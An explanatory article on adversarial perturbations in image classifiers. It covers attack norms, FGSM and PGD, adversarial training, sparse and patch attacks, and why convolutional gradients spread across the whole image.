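# Why adversarial perturbations cover the whole image, and whether non-robust features explain them

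## Adversarial perturbations and the three senses in which they are spread out

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier give a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that viewers could hardly see the difference, yet the AlexNet network labelled every altered photograph in one of the paper's figures "ostrich". When amplified and shown as an image, a perturbation usually looks like faint coloured noise over the whole frame, including the background. Researchers disagree about what this noise is. One explanation is that it exploits "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

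### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 and usually divided by 255 to give the network values between 0 and 1. Most of the experiments use one of two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 values. ImageNet is the collection used in a yearly recognition contest (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). It has more than 1.2 million images of 256 by 256 pixels in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). Image sizes vary with the network. In *LaVAN*, Karmon,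 Zoran and Goldberg (2018) gave Google's Inception v3 network images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, about 87 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

The network uses these values to compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which we can read as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the predicted label.

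The loss measures how wrong a network's prediction is. For classifiers, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over many images.

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, using the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. If the rate for a pixel's blue value is positive, raising the blue slightly increases the loss, and if it is negative, lowering the blue slightly does. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation, also used in training) computes the whole gradient.

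In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, so they raise the loss on the correct one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, say "ostrich", and lowers the loss computed as if that label were correct.

### Norms and the budget

Several definitions of a "small" perturbation are in use. Each uses a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into a single size. For example, a perturbation might change the values of a four-value image by 3, −4, 0 and 0.

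- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, here 5.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 7.
- The L0 norm is the number of values that change at all, here 2. For colour images Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels instead, and count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs.

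The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in one of these norms. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each value separately. Carlini and Wagner point out that it doesn't limit how many pixels change, and that the L2 distance can also stay small when many pixels change a little. They decline to say which norm is best, since none matches human perception of similarity.

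The usual budgets are small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, lists 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. So on CIFAR-10 an L-infinity attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, allows each to change by only 2.3 steps.

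### The gradient-sign attack and PGD

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the input gradient, throws away everything except the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

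Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and ∇ₓ L is the input gradient. A targeted attack replaces y with the target label and subtracts instead of adding.

For very small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that value. If no value may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This requires only the sign of each gradient entry, so a value with a tiny entry moves as far as one with a huge entry. Goodfellow and colleagues also calculated that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at ε. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, another Google network, gave an ImageNet photograph by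 using a step of 0.007 on that network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

FGSM would be the best possible L-infinity attack if the loss were linear within the budget, but for deep networks it is not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined a network along the line from an image to its FGSM version and found that the two lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the strict form of the linear explanation, though FGSM still fools networks often enough to be useful.

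A better attack recomputes the gradient as it goes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, became the standard version after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and take a small step of size α along its signs.
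3. Project, that is, return to the nearest point that the budget allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each value to the allowed range. Suppose a red value starts at 100, the budget is 8, the step is 2, and the random start puts the value at 103. If the gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the sign later flips because other pixels have changed, the value moves down again. With an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, so entries with larger gradients receive larger changes. The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

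On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, and tested with up to 20 steps. These settings have hardly changed since. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses the same budget and step size by default and runs 100 iterations. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were similar.

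### Adversarial training and transfer

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer perturbs the current batch of images with PGD, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, where δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training, and E is the average over the data. The strength of the inner attack matters. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget learned to cope with FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

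A standard model is a classifier trained only on ordinary images, and a robust model is one that has gone through adversarial training. Robustness is a matter of degree. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, while their wide network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Those figures are old, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at the same budget of 8/255. It still gets about one in four images wrong under attack, including those it misclassifies without one, and the best ordinary classifier in the comparison gets 99.5% of clean images right.

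A perturbation transfers when it is computed on one model but also causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this from the start on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Perturbations computed against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a separate network with two layers of 100 to misclassify 20.3% of images. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors. Some perturbations also worked against networks that shared no training images with the attacked model. Transfer lets an attacker who cannot inspect a system train a substitute, compute perturbations against it, and use them on the real system.

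How well perturbations transfer depends on the pair of models. When Mądry and colleagues computed 7-step PGD perturbations on a copy of their robust network trained in the standard way, the robust network's accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. Perturbations from an independently trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%, and perturbations computed on the network itself lowered it to 50.0%. Any account of what perturbations contain has to explain both why they transfer and why they often transfer poorly.

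### What "spread out" can mean

Karmon and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most work on adversarial examples used noise that was small but covered the entire image. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) linked this coverage to the norms, since L2 and L-infinity attacks change almost every pixel by a small amount. That is the observation to explain, but "covers the image" can refer to three different properties, and a perturbation can have some of them without the others.

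An adversarial perturbation can be spread out in three senses. The first is coverage, the share of pixels that change. A perturbation is dense if it changes nearly all of them and sparse if it changes few. The second is evenness, or how equally the total change is divided among the pixels. The third is location, or whether the background changes as well as the object that gives the image its label. Measuring coverage requires only a count of the changed pixels. Measuring evenness requires the sizes of the changes, and measuring location requires an outline of the object, which the attack algorithm does not have.

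An FGSM perturbation is spread out in all three senses. FGSM changes every value with a non-zero gradient entry by exactly ε, anywhere in the image, except for values already at the end of their range.

A perturbation can also cover the whole image without being evenly spread. For example, it could change every colour value in one 10-by-10-pixel square of a CIFAR-10 image by 6 steps out of 255, and every other value by 1 step. Its L2 length would be about 0.46, which is within the usual budget, but the square would hold about four fifths of the squared length with only a tenth of the pixels. A reader told only that all pixels changed would not know this, and printed pictures can hide it too. Szegedy and colleagues magnified their difference images tenfold around a middle grey and clipped values outside the displayable range, so a change of 13 steps looks the same on the page as one of 40.

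Location can vary separately from both. SparseFool, the attack of Modas and colleagues, fools ImageNet networks by changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network. On animal pictures these pixels tend to gather around the head, but in many cases they are also scattered over different parts of the image, so a very sparse perturbation can still spread across the image. Karmon and colleagues confined visible noise to a patch of 42 by 42 pixels near a corner, about 2% of the image, with none of it on the main object. An attacker can easily construct the reverse case by applying gradient-sign steps only inside the outline of a dog, which gives a perturbation that is even in size and dense on the dog but absent from the lawn.

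Two questions remain. The first is whether the spread comes from the norm that limits the attacker, the gradient of the network, or the statistics of the images. The second is whether a perturbation carries information about the classes or only exploits quirks of one trained network. On the second question, *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists non-robust features and the near-linearity of networks among the proposed explanations for transfer. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a perturbation could cover every pixel and have no effect on any other classifier, or change a few pixels and still carry a pattern that belongs to the target class.

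## How the limit on the perturbation decides how many pixels change

The effect of the norm is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x by multiplying each pixel value in the image x by a weight and adding up the products. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the attacker looks for the δ within the norm limit that makes w·δ largest. A deep network is nearly linear over small enough changes, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the same calculation describes a single step of an attack on a network.

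### The best perturbation under each norm

Under an L-infinity limit, the best perturbation is the FGSM step with the signs of the weights in place of the signs of the gradient. It raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

An L2 constraint limits the length of δ to ε. The product w·δ equals the length of w, times the length of δ, times the cosine of the angle between them, so the δ that raises the score most points in the same direction as w. Each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, and the score rises by ε times the length of w.

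An L1 limit caps the total absolute change across all pixels at ε. Each unit of change can raise the score by the absolute weight of the pixel that receives it, so the attacker should put all of the change into the pixel with the largest absolute weight. This raises the score by ε times that weight. If several pixels tie for the largest, the attacker can divide the change among them in any way and get the same increase.

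An L0 budget limits only the number of changed pixels. In a linear model, an attacker could therefore raise the score without limit by changing a single pixel, so an L0 attack needs a second limit, usually the range of valid pixel values. The attacker then multiplies the size of each pixel's weight by how far that pixel can move in the direction that raises the score, and changes the pixels with the largest products.

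Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) give the general rule for networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. An attack limited to size ε in the Lp norm can raise the loss by up to ε times the Lq norm of the input gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The increase therefore depends on the gradient's L1 norm under an L-infinity limit, its L2 norm under an L2 limit, and its largest absolute entry under an L1 limit. The rule is a first-order approximation, so it holds only when the loss is close to linear for perturbations within the limit.

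For example, take a four-pixel image with the weights w = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1). To compare the norms fairly, we can set each limit so that changing every pixel by 0.1 exactly reaches it. The limits are then 0.1 in L-infinity, 0.2 in L2 and 0.4 in L1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues match limits across norms in the same way.

| Norm | Budget | Best change | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.08 |
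| L2 | 0.2 | (0.171, −0.085, 0.043, 0.043) | 0.094 |
| L1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.16 |

The example ignores the limits on pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the L1 attacker could make this change only if the first pixel started at 0.6 or below.

The L-infinity limit applies only to the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker can change more pixels without exceeding it. Leaving the last two pixels unchanged would reduce the rise in the score from 0.08 to 0.06, and the largest single change would still be 0.1. The best perturbation would be the same if the last two weights were 0.001 instead of 0.1, because changing any pixel can raise the score unless its weight is exactly zero. The coverage of an L-infinity perturbation therefore doesn't show how important any pixel is. If the background of a photograph changes as much as the dog in front of it, we learn only that the background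 has some effect on the score.

The L2 perturbation also changes every pixel, but it makes larger changes to the pixels that have more effect. The first pixel accounts for 73% of the rise and the last two together for only 9%. Dropping those two and rescaling the rest would lower the rise from 0.094 to 0.089. So an L2 perturbation can change every pixel even when most of its effect comes from a few.

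The gains also depend on how unequal the weights are. Dividing the three rises by 0.4 gives 0.2, 0.235 and 0.4, which are the mean, the root mean square and the maximum of the absolute weights. If all four weights were 0.2, the rise would be 0.08 under every budget, and an L1 attacker would gain nothing by changing one pixel instead of four. A sparse perturbation has an advantage only when the norm limits the total change and some pixels matter much more than others.

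Goodfellow and colleagues tested the L-infinity case on a linear classifier, a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation consisted of the signs of the weights, and they remarked that a person could not readily see how it related to 3s and 7s. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) shows perturbations of one photograph under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. All three fool a deep network, but only the L1 perturbation is sparse.

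### Why many tiny changes add up

An L-infinity limit lets every pixel change. When the limit is small, an effective perturbation nearly has to cover the image, because no single pixel can contribute much. Suppose that n weights all have the same size m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that helps the attack then shifts the score by ε·m·n, as in the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues. If each pixel instead moves by ε in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is zero on average with a typical size of ε·m·√n. The aligned change is therefore √n times as effective as random noise of the same size per pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the ratio is about 388. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is about 55.

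This explains why a perturbation that looks like noise is so much more harmful than noise. It also implies that training on random noise should give little protection, since random noise almost never resembles the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with maxout neural networks. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel up or down at random by the full budget, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to the budget. A network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

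Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turned the same idea into a theorem about L2 distances. Place an image at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Then add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least as large as ε. The probability that the noise carries the image across the boundary is at most

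½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. In n dimensions, only about 1/√n of the length of a random perturbation points towards the boundary, the same factor as in the calculation with random signs. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to five times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

Real networks are less resistant to random noise than the bound for a flat boundary implies. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found an adversarial perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images. With noise up to twice the length of the adversarial perturbation, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% with noise up to five times the length, and 41% with noise up to ten times.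 If the boundary were flat, the share at ten times the length would be at most about 0.02%, even with 2,000 tries. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or the attack missed some shorter perturbations. Random noise is still much less effective than an adversarial perturbation of the same length, and the difference is greater for large images. On two pretrained ImageNet networks, noise up to ten times as long changed the label for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

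The theorem concerns noise of a fixed L2 length. Sutton and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed L-infinity size is a different case, because its L2 length grows with √n. In the equal-weight model, the advantage of an aligned change is still √n, but the effect of the noise need not disappear as images get larger. Their training experiments agree with the MNIST result, since adding even large random noise during training did not make the CIFAR-10 networks much less vulnerable and greatly reduced their accuracy.

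### Whether larger images are more vulnerable

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that an image with ten times as many values is less than ten times as easy to attack, because the typical weight m in the formula ε·m·n shrinks as n grows. Designers normally give a layer's initial weights a variance of 1/n, so that signals keep a constant size as they pass through the network. A typical weight then shrinks like 1/√n, and the shift grows like ε·√n. A 224-by-224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but the shift is only 7 times as large.

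They proved this square-root growth for a wide class of networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but weakened and eventually vanished as regularisation became stronger. So common networks and training methods tend to produce this growth, but it is not inevitable for large images.

Larger images aren't more vulnerable just because they have more pixels. If we turn each pixel into a block of four identical pixels and give each copy a quarter of the original weight, the image's score and the sum of the absolute weights stay the same. An L-infinity attacker therefore gains nothing from having four times as many inputs. Larger images become more vulnerable only if the typical weight shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of inputs.

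The accumulation argument is incomplete because it gives the size of the shift but not the distance to the decision boundary. A large shift is harmless if the boundary is far away. Tanay and Griffin also objected to the linear account in 2016. They proposed boundary tilting, which attributes the weakness to the angle at which the boundary passes the images, and which Sutton and colleagues include in their list of explanations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the linear account but attribute the weakness to the classifiers, not the images. They argue that higher resolution should help a classifier because neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases.

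### Attacks that may change only a few pixels

If the norm determines how many pixels change, an attacker who is penalized for each changed pixel should find sparse perturbations, provided that some pixels matter much more than others. Several attacks published between 2018 and 2021 test this.

SparseFool follows the L1 derivation closely. Modas and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Find a nearby point on the decision boundary with DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack.
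2. Treat the boundary near that point as flat, and compute its weights w.
3. Take the value with the largest absolute weight and move it as far as needed to reach the boundary.
4. If the value hits the end of its valid range first, leave it there and go on to the next largest weight.
5. If the label still hasn't changed because the real boundary is curved, start again from the new image.

The pixel range, which the four-pixel example ignored, matters in step 4. Modas and colleagues also ran a version of DeepFool with an L1 norm and no range limit. It fooled the VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. After they clipped these values to the range, the success rate dropped to 13%. SparseFool keeps values within this range from the start and needs to change about five times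 as many pixels on the same network.

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search. They allowed the one-pixel attack one pixel, then two, and so on until the label changed, and it often needed more than one. It took between 100 and 170 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on the two networks they tested, while SparseFool took less than a second.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces CornerSearch, an attack that tests pixel changes directly instead of using gradients or assuming a flat decision boundary. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, such as black, white and pure red, and ranks these changes by their effect on the classifier's scores. This takes 8,192 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. If no single change is enough, the attack combines several, drawn mostly from the top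 of the ranking, and increases their number until the label changes.

They also adapted PGD to the L0 norm. After each gradient step, the projection keeps the changes to a fixed number of pixels, chosen where the change matters most, and restores the rest to their original values. Both versions follow the same kind of gradient, but PGD with an L-infinity limit changes almost every pixel, while the L0 version changes only as many as the attacker allows. On larger images, the L0 version was the weakest of their three methods. With 100 pixels allowed, it fooled a network on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

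All of these attacks can change a pixel completely, which often leaves visible dots. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) limits both the number of changed values and the size of each change. Each value can change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 steps. The attack adds a penalty to the loss for every changed value. After each gradient step, it keeps only the changes that are large enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty starts so high that almost nothing changes, and the attack lowers it in stages until the predicted label changes.

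| Attack and source | Images | Success | Amount changed | Limit on each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack, run by Modas and colleagues | 100 from CIFAR-10, two networks | 100% | median 0.15% and 0.2% of pixels | full range |
| SparseFool, Modas and colleagues | 4,000 from ImageNet, four networks | 100% | median 0.14% to 0.29% of pixels | full range |
| CornerSearch, Croce and Hein | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 99.56% | median 2 of 1,024 pixels | full range |
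| CornerSearch, Croce and Hein | 89 from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes | 93.26% | median 50 of 50,176 pixels | full range |
| Homotopy attack, untargeted, Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 from ImageNet | 100% | mean 387 of 268,203 values | 0.05 |
| Homotopy attack, targeted, Zhu and colleagues | 100 from ImageNet, nine targets each | 100% | mean 2,706 of 268,203 values | 0.05 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the networks differ and Zhu and colleagues count colour values where the others count pixels. Croce and Hein compared two of the attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network and found that SparseFool needed a median of 12 pixels and CornerSearch only 2. The results and the networks, which include VGG, ResNet and Inception models, are also old. The counts are upper limits on what an attacker needs for these networks, since a better attack can only lower them, but we can't infer from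 them how many pixels an attacker would have to change to fool a current classifier.

Sparse perturbations don't always need extreme changes to pixel values. Modas and colleagues limited how far SparseFool could move each value from the original, and tested it on 100 ImageNet images. The attack succeeded every time at every limit they tried, and raising the limit above about 25 steps in pixel value hardly reduced the number of pixels changed. Making sparse changes invisible is harder. Croce and Hein restricted the changes to places where the picture already varies, and adjusted brightness while roughly preserving colour. Under these restrictions, their attack succeeded on ordinary networks between 50% and 70% of the time.

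The choice of pixels and colours matters a lot. As a control, Modas and colleagues set a similar number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255. This fooled the four ImageNet networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images, while SparseFool fooled them on every image. The control randomises both the position and the direction of each change, so it can't separate their effects.

### Where the changed pixels fall

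An attack that can change only some pixels could show which ones matter, which an L-infinity perturbation can't do, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhu and colleagues' attack could select individual values, some of the selected pixels were outside the object. They explain that these pixels had a stronger effect on the score. When the attack had to select whole blocks of pixels, most of the perturbations they show covered the regions that a heat-map method marked as important for the original label.

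The exception was a photograph of a killer whale. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network had come to associate killer whales with the trainers who appear beside them. The targeted attack on ImageNet also changed more values when it had to choose blocks, an average of 7,711 compared with 2,706 when it could choose freely. So the most effective values are scattered, and the block rule causes at least part of the clustering on objects. The comparison with heat maps is based on six pictures.

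Modas and colleagues saw hints of the target class in SparseFool's perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. When the network's label changed from bird to plane, the changed pixels seemed to trace wings or a tail. When it changed from another animal to deer, they lay around the head and resembled antlers. In his later thesis, Modas interprets this link between pixel positions and image content as a sign of a deep connection between adversarial perturbations and the features that networks learn.

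The transfer results give this view less support. Among three ImageNet networks, SparseFool perturbations computed on one network fooled another on 8.2% to 28.2% of images, and Modas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations are mostly specific to a network. In their control test, random changes fooled DenseNet-161 on 14.5% of images, more often than perturbations from the other two networks did (8.2% and 12.1%). Only VGG-16 was clearly more vulnerable to transferred perturbations (25.3% and 28.2%) than to random changes (18.2%). The comparison is rough, because the number of changed pixels differed between networks and the random changes went to the ends of the range. Still, it gives little reason to think that sparse perturbations mainly exploit patterns that all these networks share.

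### Training against L-infinity attacks leaves sparse attacks open

Since each norm leads to a different perturbation, a network that resists one kind could still be vulnerable to another. Modas and colleagues used SparseFool to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations. The median share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.27% (about 13 pixels) to 2.44% (about 25), so the training gave some protection but did not make the network robust to sparse attacks.

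Croce and Hein used 500 images to test networks trained in different ways. When the CornerSearch attack could change up to 10 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, accuracy fell to 2.2% for an ordinary network, 10.8% for one trained on L-infinity attacks, 13.8% for one trained on L2 attacks, and 46.0% for one trained on sparse attacks. On MNIST, with 15 pixels allowed, the L-infinity-trained network did worse than the ordinary one, with 0% accuracy compared with 9.2%.

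The measured robustness on MNIST also depended heavily on the choice of attack. SparseFool left the same L-infinity-trained network with 96% accuracy, while another attack with the same number of pixels could fool it on every image. Testing with SparseFool alone would have made the network look robust to sparse changes.

The derivation suggests why the protection is so limited. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The weights (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) receive the same penalty. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.1 can change the output by 0.08 with either set. An L1 attacker with a limit of 0.4 can change it by 0.32 with the first set but only 0.08 with the second. So L-infinity training can lower a network's total sensitivity and still leave a few pixels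 very influential. The training images also contain only small changes to each value, while CornerSearch may turn a black pixel white.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that training with one norm also protected against attacks in others. But they studied only imperceptible perturbations, so the results need not conflict. Protection can carry over between norms when every change is small, yet fail when an attacker may change a few pixels completely.

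### A patch that avoids the object

LaVAN, an attack by Karmon and colleagues, confines its noise to a small square away from the main object, which limits both how many pixels change and where they are. The noise replaces the image inside the square, and the attacker adjusts it with gradient steps that raise the score of the target class and lower the score of the class that currently scores highest.

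Karmon and colleagues tailored each noise patch to one image and one position, and allowed pixel values outside the range a real image can contain. Inception v3 then predicted the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, and some class other than the original in 98%. Moving the patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

Karmon and colleagues next trained patches on 100 images at random positions, so that one patch would work on many images. They placed each of 14 such patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. When the patches were limited to valid pixel values, the network ranked the target class first in 74.1% of cases and stopped predicting the original label in 78.9%. Without that limit, the figures were 89% and 100%. Success also depended heavily on the target class, with a baseball patch working on most images and a volcano patch rarely working.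 They suggest that a class defined by its overall shape is harder to fit into a small square.

Many of the patches that worked across images resembled their targets, with fur, eyes or a miniature outline of the object. Sparse attacks produce scattered dots instead, and the difference suggests that a perturbation picks up recognisable content when it has to work on many images. But the patches were trained and tested on the same network, so they don't show whether other networks would also respond to such content.

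Karmon and colleagues also tested whether the gradient could be used to identify the patch as the cause of the error. They took gradient steps over the whole image until the network returned to the original label, and recorded where the changes fell. In some images much of the change fell outside the patch, on the object itself, and in others hardly any fell on the patch, even though the patch alone had caused the error. The size of the gradient at a pixel can therefore be a poor guide to whether that pixel is responsible for the label.

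### What sparse success rules out

Sparse attacks can fool a network by changing a few hundred scattered values, and LaVAN can do it with a small square that doesn't touch the object. Noise across the whole image can fool the same kinds of network. The form of the perturbation depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, so dense coverage under an L-infinity budget is not evidence that a network can be fooled only by changing most of the image.

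The homotopy attack is also evidence against the equal-weight model. Its 387 changes add up to 16.4 on average, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 268,203 values had the same weight, spreading that total evenly across them would also change the label, and each value would move by only about one sixty-fourth of an 8-bit step. It is more plausible that the attack finds values whose weights are far above average. The calculation assumes that the network is roughly linear over changes of 13 steps, which may not be true, so it supports unequal weights but doesn't measure them.

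Even when some pixel values have much larger weights than others, a dense perturbation can get most of its effect from the many weak ones. Suppose that 387 values had weights 50 times as large as all the others. A sparse attack would target those values. An L-infinity attack would change all 268,203 values by the same amount, and the 387 strong ones would supply only about 7% of its effect. Both attacks could succeed on the same network, even though the L-infinity attack would work mainly through the weak values.

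An attack that succeeds by changing only a few pixels doesn't show whether the perturbation contains a useful feature of the target class. Two changed pixels could complete a pattern that really distinguishes deer from horses, or they could trigger a quirk of one trained network.

The derivation also takes the network's weights as given. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change the background without changing other pixels any less, but changing the background raises the score only if the network's gradient is not zero there. If a network's output did not depend on the background at all, FGSM would leave the background unchanged, however large the limit.

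## Why a network's gradient is non-zero across the image

An L2 perturbation follows the input gradient, so it can cover the whole image only if nearly every pixel, including those in the background, affects the network's output. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, where this effect comes from convolution, ReLU units and pooling.

### A gradient made of filter copies

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. If the result is positive, a ReLU unit passes it on, and we call the unit active. Otherwise, the unit outputs zero. Near the end of many networks, global average pooling averages the outputs over all positions.

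In a small example, a network applies the filter (1, −2, 1) to an image of six pixels in a row. The filter gives a large result when a pixel is darker than its two neighbours. It fits in four positions, and the network's score is the average of the four ReLU outputs. For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), the filter gives 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.6. The ReLU sets the middle two to zero, so the score is (0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3.

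Changing a pixel slightly affects the score only through the active windows that contain it. The first window contributes ¼(1, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0) to the gradient and the last contributes ¼(0, 0, 0, 1, −2, 1). The sum is

¼(1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1)

The gradient has a copy of the filter at every active position. It is non-zero at all six pixels, although only two of the four windows are active, and it changes sign between most neighbouring pixels because the filter does. Filters that detect edges or spots need both positive and negative weights, which is one reason a perturbation looks grainy rather than smoothly tinted.

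If all four windows were active, the overlapping copies would partly cancel, and the gradient would be ¼(1, −1, 0, 0, −1, 1), which is zero at the two middle pixels. The ReLU prevents this cancellation by switching off the middle windows. But if it left only the first window active, the gradient would be zero at the last three pixels.

A pixel has zero gradient only if no active window contains it or if the contributions cancel exactly. Both are rare in a real network. The first layer applies dozens of filters at every position, and some of them are usually active even on plain sky. Units in later layers depend on larger areas of the image, so a unit centred on a dog typically depends on some of the lawn around it as well.

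Average pooling then gives every position the same weight, ¼ in the example, whether or not it lies on the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) computes a separate prediction for each position before the averaging, and tracks these predictions during a targeted PGD attack towards the class "sombrero". The attack flipped particular positions to "sombrero", rather than shifting all of them evenly, until the flipped positions outweighed the correct evidence in the average.

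### Why depth makes the gradient noisier

In a deep network, many paths connect a pixel to the output, each running through one unit per layer. The gradient at that pixel is a sum over the paths whose units are all active, and each of these paths adds the product of the weights along it. A small change to the image can switch units on or off, which adds paths to the sum or removes them.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the correlation between the gradients for two different images in a network with random initial weights. They assumed that each image activates half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both images. Each layer then halves the share of one image's active paths that are also active for the other. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about one in a thousand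 for ten layers.

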